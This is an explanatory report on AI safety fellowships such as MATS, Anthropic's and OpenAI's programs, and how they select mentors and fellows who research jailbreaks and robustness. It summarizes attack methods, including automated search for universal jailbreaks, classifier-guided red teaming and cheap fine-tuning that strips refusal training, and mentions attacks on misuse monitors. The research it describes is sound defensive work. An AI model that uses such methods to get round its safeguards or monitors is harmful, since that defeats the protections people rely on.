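# Safety fellowships and mentorship programs as routes into jailbreak and robustness research

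## What safety fellowships are and why they took up jailbreak research

Safety fellowships are short, mentored research programs, most of them paid, that bring newcomers into AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse or their own behavior. Each fellow works on a project for between nine weeks and five months under a mentor, an established researcher who usually works at an AI company, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. Fellows aim to produce a public result, most often a paper. MATS, a nonprofit whose name once stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, has had 631 participants since late 2021. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

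Fellows study many things, from how neural networks work internally to ways to verify international agreements on AI. Some attack language models or build defenses against these attacks, and at least one such project has been used in a product. According to Anthropic, an early fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of dangerous jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and it became a key component of the company's ASL-3 safeguards, which are protections for models that might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

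### The vocabulary of attack and defense

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, be refused, and then disguise the request until the chatbot answers. Researchers worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work across many harmful requests, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

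*Adversarial robustness* is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. For example, a spam filter is robust to misspelling if it still catches junk mail after the spammer misspells every suspicious word. Because the inputs are chosen to cause failure, a chatbot can answer millions of ordinary users properly and still have poor robustness if a determined person can find one phrasing that breaks it.

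A *safeguard* is any measure that blocks misuse of a model. Examples include refusal training and *classifiers*, which are separate models that flag harmful inputs or outputs. A classifier might cut off a reply that starts to give a recipe for a toxin. If a product uses both safeguards, an attacker has to get past both, so the product may be hard to misuse even if its model alone is easy to jailbreak.

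*Red teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. A developer that pays outsiders for each jailbreak they report is red teaming its own product. Consent separates this from misuse, even when the inputs are identical.

Jailbreak research usually measures attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output. The rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of attempts therefore has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

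### How attacks on language models became a research subject

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks users were trading prompts that got around its refusals. Researchers had already spent most of a decade fooling image classifiers with changes too slight for a person to notice. ChatGPT was a different kind of target because it had been trained to decline certain requests, and millions of people could test whether it did. Refusals are convenient to study because an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, and the developer wants to know too. During 2023, academic and company researchers began to study jailbreaks systematically, using fixed sets of harmful requests, automated searches for inputs that worked, and attack success rate as a common measure. When Anthropic launched its fellowship in 2024, it could point applicants to earlier work that its researchers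 had done with outside collaborators, including *Many-shot jailbreaking* and a study of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models.

Newcomers could take up jailbreak research because it needed little equipment. Studying how a large model learns requires its weights and a good deal of computing power, but testing its refusals takes an account and some persistence, and the tester can judge a first result by reading the reply. MATS's *Program Overview*, written when the program was recruiting for early 2025, lists "group-jailbreaking Bing chat", Microsoft's chatbot, among the impromptu office events of earlier cohorts. Fellows inside a developer's own program use much the same tools. Anthropic's job post for its May and July 2026 cohorts told applicants that they would work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, the paid interfaces through which any programmer can query a company's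 model. Thorough work is more expensive. Testing one attack against several models, with enough requests and repeated tries to give a reliable success rate, takes many thousands of queries, which are part of what a fellowship's compute budget pays for.

### Three kinds of program

Independent mentorship programs operate outside AI developers and recruit mentors from many employers. MATS is the best known. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran its trial in late 2021 with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. The subject was some way from jailbreaks. Each fellow distilled and expanded an existing essay on alignment theory, which the organizers defined as reasoning from first principles as opposed to running experiments. The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, and the next, in the winter of ChatGPT's release, had 58 fellows and 17 mentors,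 according to its *Winter 2023* page. For the summer of 2026, MATS planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its track for experimental work now covers red teaming and robustness.

The number of fellows per mentor thus fell from more than four to just over one. The comparison is rough because some mentors now supervise projects jointly, but it suggests that MATS grew mainly by adding research agendas. MATS places each fellow in a *stream*, a group attached to one mentor or mentor team with its own agenda. After the main program, fellows can apply for an *extension phase* of six to twelve more months of funding.

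The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) requires less time, with mentees working remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week. Undergraduates can apply, and the spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. According to SPAR, student-oriented groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized the early rounds. Kairos, which works to build the AI safety field, took over starting with the spring 2025 round. Pivotal, by contrast, brings about 25 fellows to a shared office in London for nine weeks of full-time work. Since 2025, its applicants have applied to named mentors from the start, a change Pivotal announced in *Applications open*.

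Several smaller programs follow a similar pattern. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes LASR Labs, where small teams in London take a project from idea to publication in 13 weeks, and the ten-week ERA fellowship in Cambridge. It also lists AI Safety Camp, which takes applications to join project teams until November 29, 2026.

Developer-run fellowships draw their mentors from one AI company, which also sets the research priorities. Anthropic began with a six-month pilot of 10 to 15 fellows and now runs several four-month cohorts a year. Its fellows are not employees. The program has expanded beyond safety. For the January 2027 cohort, the notice in USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* lists separate tracks for AI security, machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in April 2026, with robustness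 among the priority areas. Its fellows receive API credits but no access to internal systems. This limits robustness research, because a fellow who sees only a model's replies can measure whether an attack works but can say much less about why a safeguard failed.

Hosted fellowships place people at a research center independent of developers and of any single mentor. The clearest case is the *Astra Fellowship* at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, where fellows spend five months working under outside mentors with support from research managers and career advisers. Constellation also handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and provides the Berkeley workspace for both developers' fellows, so hosted and developer-run fellowships are less distinct than their names suggest. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits that do robustness research, would also belong here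 if they host fellows, but the table below omits them because no such program has been confirmed.

Residencies resemble hosted fellowships but suit more experienced researchers. According to Larkin's map, the MATS Residency lasts 6 to 24 months, pays a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and takes up to 30 researchers a year who bring their own research agendas. For most newcomers, it is a step to take after a fellowship rather than a way into the field.

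### Dates, sizes and budgets

The table gives the most recent figure for each program and the cohort to which it applies. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Program | Operator | First cohort | Length | Latest cohort size | Pay | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS Research | Trial in late 2021; full program in summer 2022 | 12 weeks (winter 2027) | 120 planned (summer 2026) | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals (winter 2027) | Up to $16,000 a month on technical streams, $8,000 on others (winter 2027) |
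| SPAR | Kairos | — | 3 months, part-time (spring 2026) | Over 200 expected (fall 2025) | None; volunteer program (spring 2025) | — |
| Pivotal | Pivotal | — | 9 weeks (summer 2026) | About 25 (summer 2026) | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, in total (summer 2026) | Over £2,500 in total (applications due November 2025) |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | March 2025 | 4 months (2026) | — | $3,850 a week (May and July 2026) | About $15,000 a month (2026) |
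| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly 5 months (2026–27) | — | Monthly stipend, amount — | API credits, amount — |
| Astra Fellowship | Constellation | — | 5 months (2026) | — | $8,400 a month (2026) | About $15,000 a month (2026) |

MATS's pages show figures from different cohorts side by side. The home page still lists $1,250 a week in pay and $2,000 a week for compute, which match the $5,000 and $8,000 a month that MATS offered for its ten-week autumn 2026 cohort. The application page for winter 2027 lists $19,200 in pay and $24,000 for compute over the whole program, or $6,400 and $8,000 a month over three months. The $8,000 is the lower of the two monthly compute limits. Between the two cohorts, MATS raised pay by 28 percent and doubled the compute available to technical fellows.

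The stipend and compute budget given above for Astra come from a fellowship listing with a deadline of May 3, 2026. Pivotal's summer stipend comes from its call for applicants, and its compute figure comes from *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, which advertised the seventh cohort. SPAR's status as a volunteer program comes from its website for the spring 2025 round.

Anthropic, Astra and MATS differ far more in pay than in compute. Anthropic's weekly stipend is about 2.4 times MATS's, although MATS also houses and feeds its fellows. A technical fellow at any of the three can spend around $15,000 a month on experiments, which covers many queries to commercial models and renting machines to run open ones. Pivotal offers less of both, especially compute. In London, Anthropic pays £2,310 a week, roughly three and a half times what an ordinary Pivotal fellow receives. Nine weeks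 of Anthropic's compute budget would be about $31,000, compared with the £2,500 or more that Pivotal advertised. A Pivotal fellow with a few thousand pounds for compute in total would have to choose a narrower robustness question or find a mentor with resources to share.

The table is too incomplete to show how many newcomers entered AI safety through fellowships in a given year, let alone how many of them worked on jailbreaks. Anthropic gives a running total of fellows but no size for its latest cohort, and OpenAI's announcement has no cohort size and no amounts for pay or compute. The number of SPAR mentees can't be worked out from its 130 projects, because a project can take more than one. The table also lacks starting dates for SPAR, Pivotal and Astra, and the size of any Astra cohort. AI Safety Camp has no row because its length, size, pay and compute are all missing.

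### Who chose the questions

Some researchers mentor in more than one of these programs. Nina Panickssery was a MATS scholar in the summer of 2023, then joined Anthropic, has since mentored cohorts at both MATS and SPAR, and is on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its own fellows. One person's research interests can therefore reach newcomers through several programs. This raises a recurring question in the history of these programs, which is whether mentors and program priorities decided which robustness problems newcomers worked on.

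Fellows, rather than the fellowship programs, may plausibly have chosen jailbreak research. Jailbreaks were in the news and took few resources to study, so a newcomer with access to a chatbot might well have picked them without any prompting from a mentor. Anthropic's procedure is consistent with either explanation, since its mentors pitch project ideas and the fellows then choose among them and shape the one they take. A fellow can choose freely from such a list without having any say over what is on it. Before that, the program decides, unseen by applicants, which mentors get a funded place for a fellow. If none of those mentors cares about robustness, a fellow who does will probably end up working on something else.

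Only papers with a documented link to a program, through their acknowledgements, author affiliations or the program's own page, can serve as evidence on the question. A former fellow's later jailbreak paper may owe nothing to the fellowship, so counting it could overstate the mentors' influence.

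## How programs choose mentors and mentors choose fellows

MATS has published a detailed account of how it picks mentors and fellows, and its fifth cohort (winter 2023–24) illustrates the whole procedure. Sixty-three fellows did research in that cohort from January 8 to March 15, 2024, most of them in Berkeley.

MATS chose mentors first and then looked for fellows who met their requirements. It did this because the number of fellows it could afford depended partly on how much funders liked that cohort's mentors, and because it thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects.

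### Six heuristics for choosing mentors

Prospective mentors sent in an expression of interest, and the MATS executive, the small group that runs the program, reviewed it. The executive wanted a varied set of research agendas, so that some would still be useful if others failed. This makes mentors hard to rank one by one, because the value of adding one depends on which mentors with similar or complementary agendas MATS has already chosen. MATS simplified the problem by planning one cohort at a time, and it judged each candidate mainly by six questions:

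1. How much would this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI, at the margin?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much would MATS learn by supporting the agenda, and could it change how the field thinks?
4. How much experience does the person have in research and in mentoring?
5. What would the person do with the time if MATS did not support them?
6. How would supporting this person and their fellows affect ideas and talent across AI safety?

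The list doesn't mention robustness or any other subject. MATS accepted a jailbreak researcher as a mentor if the executive and the experts it consulted thought the work reduced catastrophic risk. The fifth question may have counted against some of them. MATS's example was a mentor who already had plenty of students from a university and would gain little from the program. University groups had taken up jailbreaks quickly during 2023, so a professor in that area may have needed MATS less than someone with an unusual agenda and no students.

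### From slots to fellows

The mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could fund, so its executive divided the slots according to how much one more fellow would be worth with each mentor, up to a cap the mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four slots before a newer one got any, but a newer mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Most mentors received fewer slots than they had asked for, although two ended up above their cap. MATS also made room for about 18 more fellows by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour.

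Mentors' time was a limit as well as money. In a survey, 95 percent of mentors said that an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and 20 percent said it would have taken time from their other fellows. Mentors with full research schedules thus had a reason to prefer fellows who could advance their existing work.

Each mentor then chose from the people who had applied to them. MATS admitted about 15 percent of its 429 applicants. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. These rates don't average to the overall rate because some people applied to several mentors and were counted once for each. A low rate could mean that a mentor was popular, had few slots or set a high bar.

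Most mentors set applicants demanding questions or tasks. Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem. Jessica Rumbelow asked what an applicant could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone, and how the answer would change with access to gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. Attackers face the same difference in access, though her question wasn't about jailbreaks. MATS preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one, since it expected most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people.

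For streams that ran experiments, MATS also bought programming tests from CodeSignal. It could afford them for only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors chose who took them. Forty percent of admitted fellows had the maximum score of 600, compared with 15 percent of applicants. Mentors could still ignore the results. One mentor rejected two applicants, one with a perfect score and one with a nearly perfect score, and later wished for applicants with more programming experience.

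Nanda used a trial period as well. He accepted 30 people into a remote training phase of about a month, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and kept 10 for the main program. He still selects separately, and for summer 2026 MATS (2025) planned a five-week online phase for his top 32 or so candidates, with places for about eight of them. Few other applicants got as good a chance to show a mentor what they could do, but it was open only to people willing to spend a month on Nanda's subject.

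### The mentors who worked on attacks and safeguards

MATS reported 20 mentors for its winter 2023–24 cohort in its summary and 23 in its full list. It didn't explain the difference, but the summary may have counted four New York University researchers who ran a stream together as one mentor.

At least three of the 23 had recently published on attacks or safeguards. Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had written *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) with Zifan Wang and colleagues. They used a computer search instead of human ingenuity to find universal jailbreaks on openly available models, and the text it produced often worked on commercial chatbots too. Zou had also led *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and altering a model's internal activity to detect or change traits such as honesty.

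Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, studied red teaming in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) with Jason Lin and colleagues. Automated red teaming usually starts with a classifier that already recognizes the bad output. To work without one, Casper's team sampled a model's outputs, had people label them, trained a classifier on the labels and used it to guide the search for prompts. They used this method to get GPT-3 to make false statements.

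Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, had mentored at MATS before. He had also written *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) with Simon Lermen and Charlie Rogers-Smith. For less than $200, they fine-tuned a model that anyone can download so that it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests. This isn't a jailbreak in the strict sense, since the attacker changes the model and not just the input, but it shows that refusal training offers little protection once an attacker has the model's weights.

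The list of mentors had changed since applications opened. The MATS announcement also named Ethan Perez, Owain Evans and Buck Shlegeris, none of whom was among the final 23. Perez was lead author on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), so the cohort lost another mentor with a record of attack research.

### Calculating a cohort's share of robustness work

The number of robustness mentors says little by itself, because one mentor may have ten fellows and another only one. A better measure weights each mentor by slots:

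R = Σ s_m r_m / Σ s_m

Here s_m is the number of slots mentor m receives, r_m is the fraction of that mentor's projects that are on robustness, and the sums run over all mentors in a cohort. R is the share of the cohort working on robustness if each mentor's projects have about the same number of fellows.

The following example is invented. A cohort has 60 fellows. One mentor has four slots and works only on robustness, another has four slots and devotes half of the projects to it, and nobody else works on it. The numerator is 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 6, so R is 6/60, or 10 percent. The program then adds one robustness mentor with four slots:

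- If new funding pays for the slots, the cohort grows to 64 and R becomes 10/64, or about 15.6 percent.
- If the slots come from mentors who do no robustness work, the cohort stays at 60 and R becomes 10/60, or about 16.7 percent.
- If they come from the mentor who does half robustness work, R becomes only 8/60, or about 13.3 percent, because the cohort loses two robustness fellows as it gains four.

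A single decision about a mentor changes the share by three to seven percentage points, whereas one fellow who persuades a mentor to take on a jailbreak project changes it by less than two.

For the real cohort, R can be estimated only roughly. Zou, Casper and Ladish were 13 percent of the 23 mentors, so R would be about 13 percent if they had an average number of slots, their fellows worked only on robustness and no other mentor's fellows did. But slots were far from even, and Nanda alone had 10 of the 63 fellows. It is also impossible to tell from R who chose the subject, because r_m counts the projects that fellows ended up with. A high value could come from a mentor who insisted on robustness or from fellows who kept asking for it.

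### Could one program steer the field?

The sixth heuristic came from a worry that MATS might unintentionally change the make-up of the whole field if it backed too many mentors with one style of research. The program had about 60 fellows in a field that it estimated at 500 technical researchers.

Sixty fellows equal 12 percent of a field of 500 researchers, but that overstates the effect of a single cohort, because some fellows would have entered the field anyway and others leave it. The effect on a small specialty could be much larger. If 40 of the 500 researchers worked on robustness (another invented figure), the four extra fellows in the example above would add 10 percent to that group but less than 1 percent to the field. The effect would also build up if several cohorts in a row favored the same specialty.

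MATS couldn't avoid steering the field by leaving the choice of subjects to applicants, because people apply partly based on who is mentoring. Someone who wants to study jailbreaks has less reason to apply to a cohort without a robustness mentor. Limiting a popular subject also steers the field. After the winter cohort, MATS decided that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had taken up too much of the program and planned to reduce its share. It also planned to consult a board of senior researchers when choosing mentors.

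### Advisors for mentors, central tests for fellows

For its winter 2024–25 cohort of about 80 fellows, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows. It listed around 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and ended up with the 12 who were available. The advisors rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows each should have and declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also chose some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset any bias among the advisors.

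MATS sorted the mentors into five tracks:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they could do even if they worked against their operators. Agency covers theories of how AI agents choose and cooperate. Robustness has no row of its own and could fall under either of the first two rows, which together had 41 of the 77 fellows, so we can't calculate R from the table.

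Half of the advisors worked on some kind of interpretability, yet interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate of any track. This is evidence against advisors favoring their own specialty, but it doesn't rule out favoritism toward particular people. Half also worked on control or red teaming, which MATS counted as one category. The advisors MATS later named include Perez, Shlegeris, Nanda and Adam Gleave, whose nonprofit, FAR.AI, works on robustness. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves.

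MATS named its advisors only after commenters objected to their anonymity. One commenter on the MATS post argued that statistics about unnamed advisors gave outsiders almost no way to check the process. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, then published the names of all but two advisors, who had not agreed to this. For summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor, MATS kept the ten advisors it had named and added five more.

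MATS changed how it chose fellows as well. In earlier cohorts, applicants had to apply to at least one stream, and MATS warned that the later interviews and tests were not standardized between streams. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the summer 2024 cohort explains that each mentor sent MATS a ranking, and MATS made offers from the top until it had filled the mentor's slots. The applicant spent 31 hours on the process and concluded that research close to the mentor's own interests mattered much more than other experience. Mentors had asked mostly about two projects, one of which was a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models.

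This system became harder to run as applications grew. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, there were 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Central review began in part with the winter 2026 cohort. The full version for summer 2026 had three stages, as MATS (2026) describes in an unsigned analysis of the program's application records:

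1. Applicants gave their background and picked broad tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications against set criteria. In the empirical track, which includes red teaming and robustness, the overall score was 50 percent research skills, 35 percent technical ability and 15 percent soft skills. About 600 people advanced.
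3. Applicants chose streams, and each stream ranked the people who had applied to it. MATS made about 120 offers.

The second stage favored applicants whose experience matched the streams they had applied to. The research-skills score kept its full value if that experience was directly relevant, but was multiplied by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. On a 100-point scale, an applicant with 80 points for research skills would lose 16 points from the overall score for having a distant background. An experienced jailbreak researcher would therefore score higher in a cohort with robustness streams than in one without them, even before any mentor saw the application.

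Central scoring doesn't seem to have changed how good mentors thought their fellows were. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026, which includes the partly central review but not the full version. The records also cast doubt on the programming test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher CodeSignal score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time, but among admitted fellows the score had almost no relation to their mentors' later ratings. Some of that weakness is to be expected, because the rejected applicants, many with low scores, were never rated. The analysis is also more reliable for its counts than for its commentary. In the comparison of cohorts, the text describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but the table beside it shows a fall from 44 to 35 percent.

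Of the 108 people who accepted a summer 2026 offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and the remaining 18 joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Applicants' preferences clearly influenced placement among the streams MATS had approved. For winter 2027, MATS kept the central tests and added a final match that uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings.

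The choice of mentor can also matter less than it seems. The blogger yeedrag, who had done red-teaming research at an insurance company, spent 22 hours applying for the winter 2026 MATS cohort, 13 of them on individual streams. A mentor whose stream yeedrag hadn't applied to sent a test, but it didn't lead to an offer. The Astra Fellowship reused the references and programming score from the MATS application and accepted yeedrag the same season, after a five-hour research assessment and an interview. In SPAR, where people apply to individual projects, the choice of project greatly affects the odds. In fall 2025, its most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five.

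### Selection at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's fellows go through project selection and mentor matching as part of the program. Anthropic told applicants that this step took place in March 2025 for the first cohort, shortly before its fellows were due to start. Candidates send references and samples of their work, then go through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Applicants compete for places in the program more than for a place with one mentor, so a person interested in jailbreaks can get in without first persuading a robustness researcher. Once admitted, though, that person may find that the robustness mentors have no project available.

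Anthropic says that it cares much more about research ability than credentials, and that fellows need neither a doctorate nor published papers. By default, it considers each candidate for all of its workstreams, the separate branches of the program, but it also asks which ones they prefer. The potential mentors vary by job post. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, one Anthropic post listed Jan Leike, and another listed Nicholas Carlini and Keane Lucas. MATS also advertised Carlini, who is known for his work on attacking machine-learning systems, as a mentor for winter 2026, along with Perez and Casper. A newcomer could therefore reach Carlini through either program, though the two select people quite differently.

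MATS also combines the two approaches. One of its streams has a single application for a group of mentors at Anthropic, and MATS considers each applicant for all of them. This stream, too, admits fellows before they have a project.

OpenAI's announcement listed its priority research areas, including robustness and severe misuse, but did not name mentors or say how many fellows each would take. An applicant proposing jailbreak research therefore had to write for the company's stated priorities, whereas a MATS applicant could read a particular researcher's papers and write for that researcher. OpenAI took applications from April 6 to May 3, 2026, promised to review every one, and said it would notify successful applicants by July 25. It asked for references and said it would prioritize research ability, technical judgment and execution over particular credentials.

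## How a fellow's research question is chosen, supervised and finished

MATS (2026) told applicants that fellows usually work out a project with their mentor in the early weeks, often by refining or rethinking an initial idea. Some mentors assign a project, some offer a list, some help a fellow turn a rough idea into a workable one, and a few leave the choice open.

MATS found that mentors in its winter 2023–24 cohort most commonly shaped the fellow's research. Others had more control over the choice, and assigned topics or presented a list. "Shaping" can mean anything from suggesting that the fellow test a jailbreak on two more models to talking them out of studying jailbreaks at all. The finding therefore shows that fellows often had a say in their question, but not how large a say.

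### Assignments, lists and pitches

MATS's 2026 stream descriptions differ in how much choice they give fellows over their projects. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign each fellow a direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might work against their operators, assigns projects by default but will listen to fellows' proposals. One Google DeepMind mentor puts fellows in teams of two or three on projects from a set list and warns them not to expect to work on their own ideas. Another proposes about five projects and will consider a fellow's own idea if it is promising and fits the mentor's research interests. The New York University mentors set a similar condition for fellows' own ideas in winter 2023–24.

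The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a red-teaming stream. According to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*, fellows choose from research directions set by the team, including automated tests of misuse safeguards, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and benchmarks for detecting misuse spread over several exchanges. Fellows may propose something else, but the team doesn't promise to accept it.

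Other mentors talk through ideas with each fellow. One such mentor wants demonstrations of how to hack real AI deployments, to push companies to fix the underlying problems. A fellow working with this mentor can presumably influence which product to attack, but has little reason to join unless they want to attack one.

Fellows can also have an open choice of question because their mentor isn't very involved. One fellow in winter 2023–24 said that their mentor knew the project only at a high level, which was good for intellectual freedom but left the fellow wanting more help. Another said that the overall direction was open-ended and that they were mostly on their own. Neel Nanda's fellows, by contrast, had a question before the main program started, because the pairs he accepted continued projects they had begun in his two-week research sprint.

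In Anthropic's MATS stream, as in the company's own fellowship, mentors pitch projects to fellows, who may also pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try out projects and see which look feasible before they submit their preferences. Assignments start in the second week, and whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. Anthropic planned a similar process for the October 2025 cohort of its own fellowship, with several project discussions in the first week.

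When mentors pitch projects, they limit how many fellows can work on robustness, and the fellows' choices determine how many do. Suppose mentors pitch 30 projects, 3 of them on robustness, to 12 fellows who each take a different one. The share of the cohort working on robustness could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent (3 of 12). It could be higher only if a fellow persuaded a mentor to supervise a robustness project the fellow proposed.

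Mentors also filter projects before fellows see them. One Google DeepMind mentor proposes about five projects, choosing ones that seem both important for safety and tractable, so that fellows are likely to succeed. This probably excludes important robustness questions that nobody could answer in three months.

### Mentor hours and research managers

The median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. The average was three hours, because some mentors gave much more time. Two hours a week is 20 hours over the ten-week program, or about 5 percent of a full-time fellow's working time. MATS now tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week, plus messages. UK AISI's red team offers a one-hour individual meeting every week and a team meeting every two weeks. On some projects in Anthropic's MATS stream, fellows also meet daily without their mentors.

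Mentors who supervise for an hour a week seem to influence the research question more than the daily work. They can rule out a project in one conversation, but they can't supervise hundreds of experiments in that time. Two fellows' accounts are consistent with this. One praised their mentor's advice about research directions and said they would have done far less valuable work alone. Another had only 20 to 30 minutes a week with a remote mentor near the end and spent most of it reporting progress.

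MATS staff fill part of the gap. In the summer of 2023, they did this through Scholar Support, an optional coaching service for research planning, productivity and careers. MATS reported that 49 of 60 fellows used it at least once, for an average of 3.4 hours each over the program. The coaches didn't usually meet mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so problems common to a stream were hard to see.

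Research management at MATS began as a pilot during the autumn 2023 extension phase, with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, a red-teaming researcher at Anthropic. A MATS coordinator in London held a mandatory weekly check-in with each fellow about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a weekly report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS made research management its main form of support for the next cohort, and 92 percent of the 56 fellows who answered that cohort's final survey had met a research manager at least once.

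Research managers now meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* lists duties such as giving feedback on papers, joining a research team in a supporting role and making sure each project has a sound plan. The managers seem to affect the speed of the work more than its subject. One mentor thought the stream would probably have settled on the same direction without a manager, but later. The median fellow and the median mentor both estimated that research management helped them get 10 percent more done, though they were guessing at what would have happened without it.

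MATS influenced the question more directly by requiring every fellow in winter 2023–24 to submit a research plan halfway through the program. Alumni graded the plan out of 100 points, with 20 for the danger that motivated the work, 40 for how the work would reduce that danger and 40 for the planned activities and results. A fellow who had found a clever jailbreak would therefore have scored poorly without explaining what harm it could lead to and how studying it would help. This probably favored robustness questions about catastrophic misuse over questions about rude or embarrassing replies.

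### What time and access allow

The table compares the main limits on a project.

| Program | Time for the project | Models available | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, empirical track | 10 weeks (autumn 2026) or 12 weeks (winter 2027), before any extension | Depends on the stream | Paper, evaluation suite, open-source tool or technical report |
| MATS, UK AISI red team | Same as other streams | Includes frontier models before their release | Paper or blog post, if appropriate |
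| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, with a possible extension (2026) | Mainly open-source models and public APIs | Public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 21 weeks (2026–27) | API credits, but no internal systems | Substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |

Choosing a project takes up part of a fellow's time. A fellow in Anthropic's MATS stream who spends the first week on trials has nine or eleven weeks left. Mentors have also overestimated what fits in a program this short. In winter 2023–24, many fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for too much from ten weeks.

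It is reasonable to infer that these limits steer fellows toward particular robustness questions, since some are much easier to finish under them, though the programs don't say so. For example, a fellow might study whether a chatbot that refuses a harmful request at the start of a conversation still refuses it fifty messages later. With access to public APIs, the fellow can test several commercial models in a few weeks and report an attack success rate for each. If the fellow publishes the test conversations and the scoring method, other researchers can use them as a benchmark. OpenAI's fellowship explicitly accepts benchmarks and datasets as results, so a fellow there doesn't need a new defense to finish successfully.

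When a fellow tests a model through an API, the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time. The fellow may then have to repeat the experiments and may not be able to tell what changed. Models with public weights avoid this problem. A fellow can download a small one, train it to keep refusing in long conversations and check whether the training holds up against new attacks. The fellow can also examine the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it complies. Small open models are therefore well suited to trying out defenses, though a defense that works on them may fail on a much larger model.

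A fellow cannot change how a frontier model is trained. To test whether a different approach to refusal training would protect such a model without making it less useful, the fellow would need the developer's data, training code and computers. A MATS technical fellow can spend at most $48,000 on compute in the three months of the winter 2027 program, while training a frontier model costs at least tens of millions of dollars. Some developers sell fine-tuning (additional training) through their APIs, which lets a fellow adjust a finished model but not redo its earlier training.

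Fellows in UK AISI's stream can use the institute's computing resources and unreleased frontier models, and they may work with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If a fellow finds a weakness before release, the developer has a chance to fix it before the public can exploit it. Suggested projects include attacks on monitoring systems that track a user across several exchanges. These systems would be hard for an outsider to study through a public API, since a monitor may flag a conversation without the user knowing.

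Even so, most of the team's suggested projects are tests of safeguards or tools for testing them. Data poisoning is a partial exception because it concerns training, but fellows presumably study it on models small enough to train for the purpose. The access may also come with restrictions. The team encourages fellows to publish "if appropriate", and fellows need a mentor's approval and any necessary agreements to collaborate with outsiders. A newcomer who needs a paper to get a job might prefer to study an open model and be free to publish everything about it.

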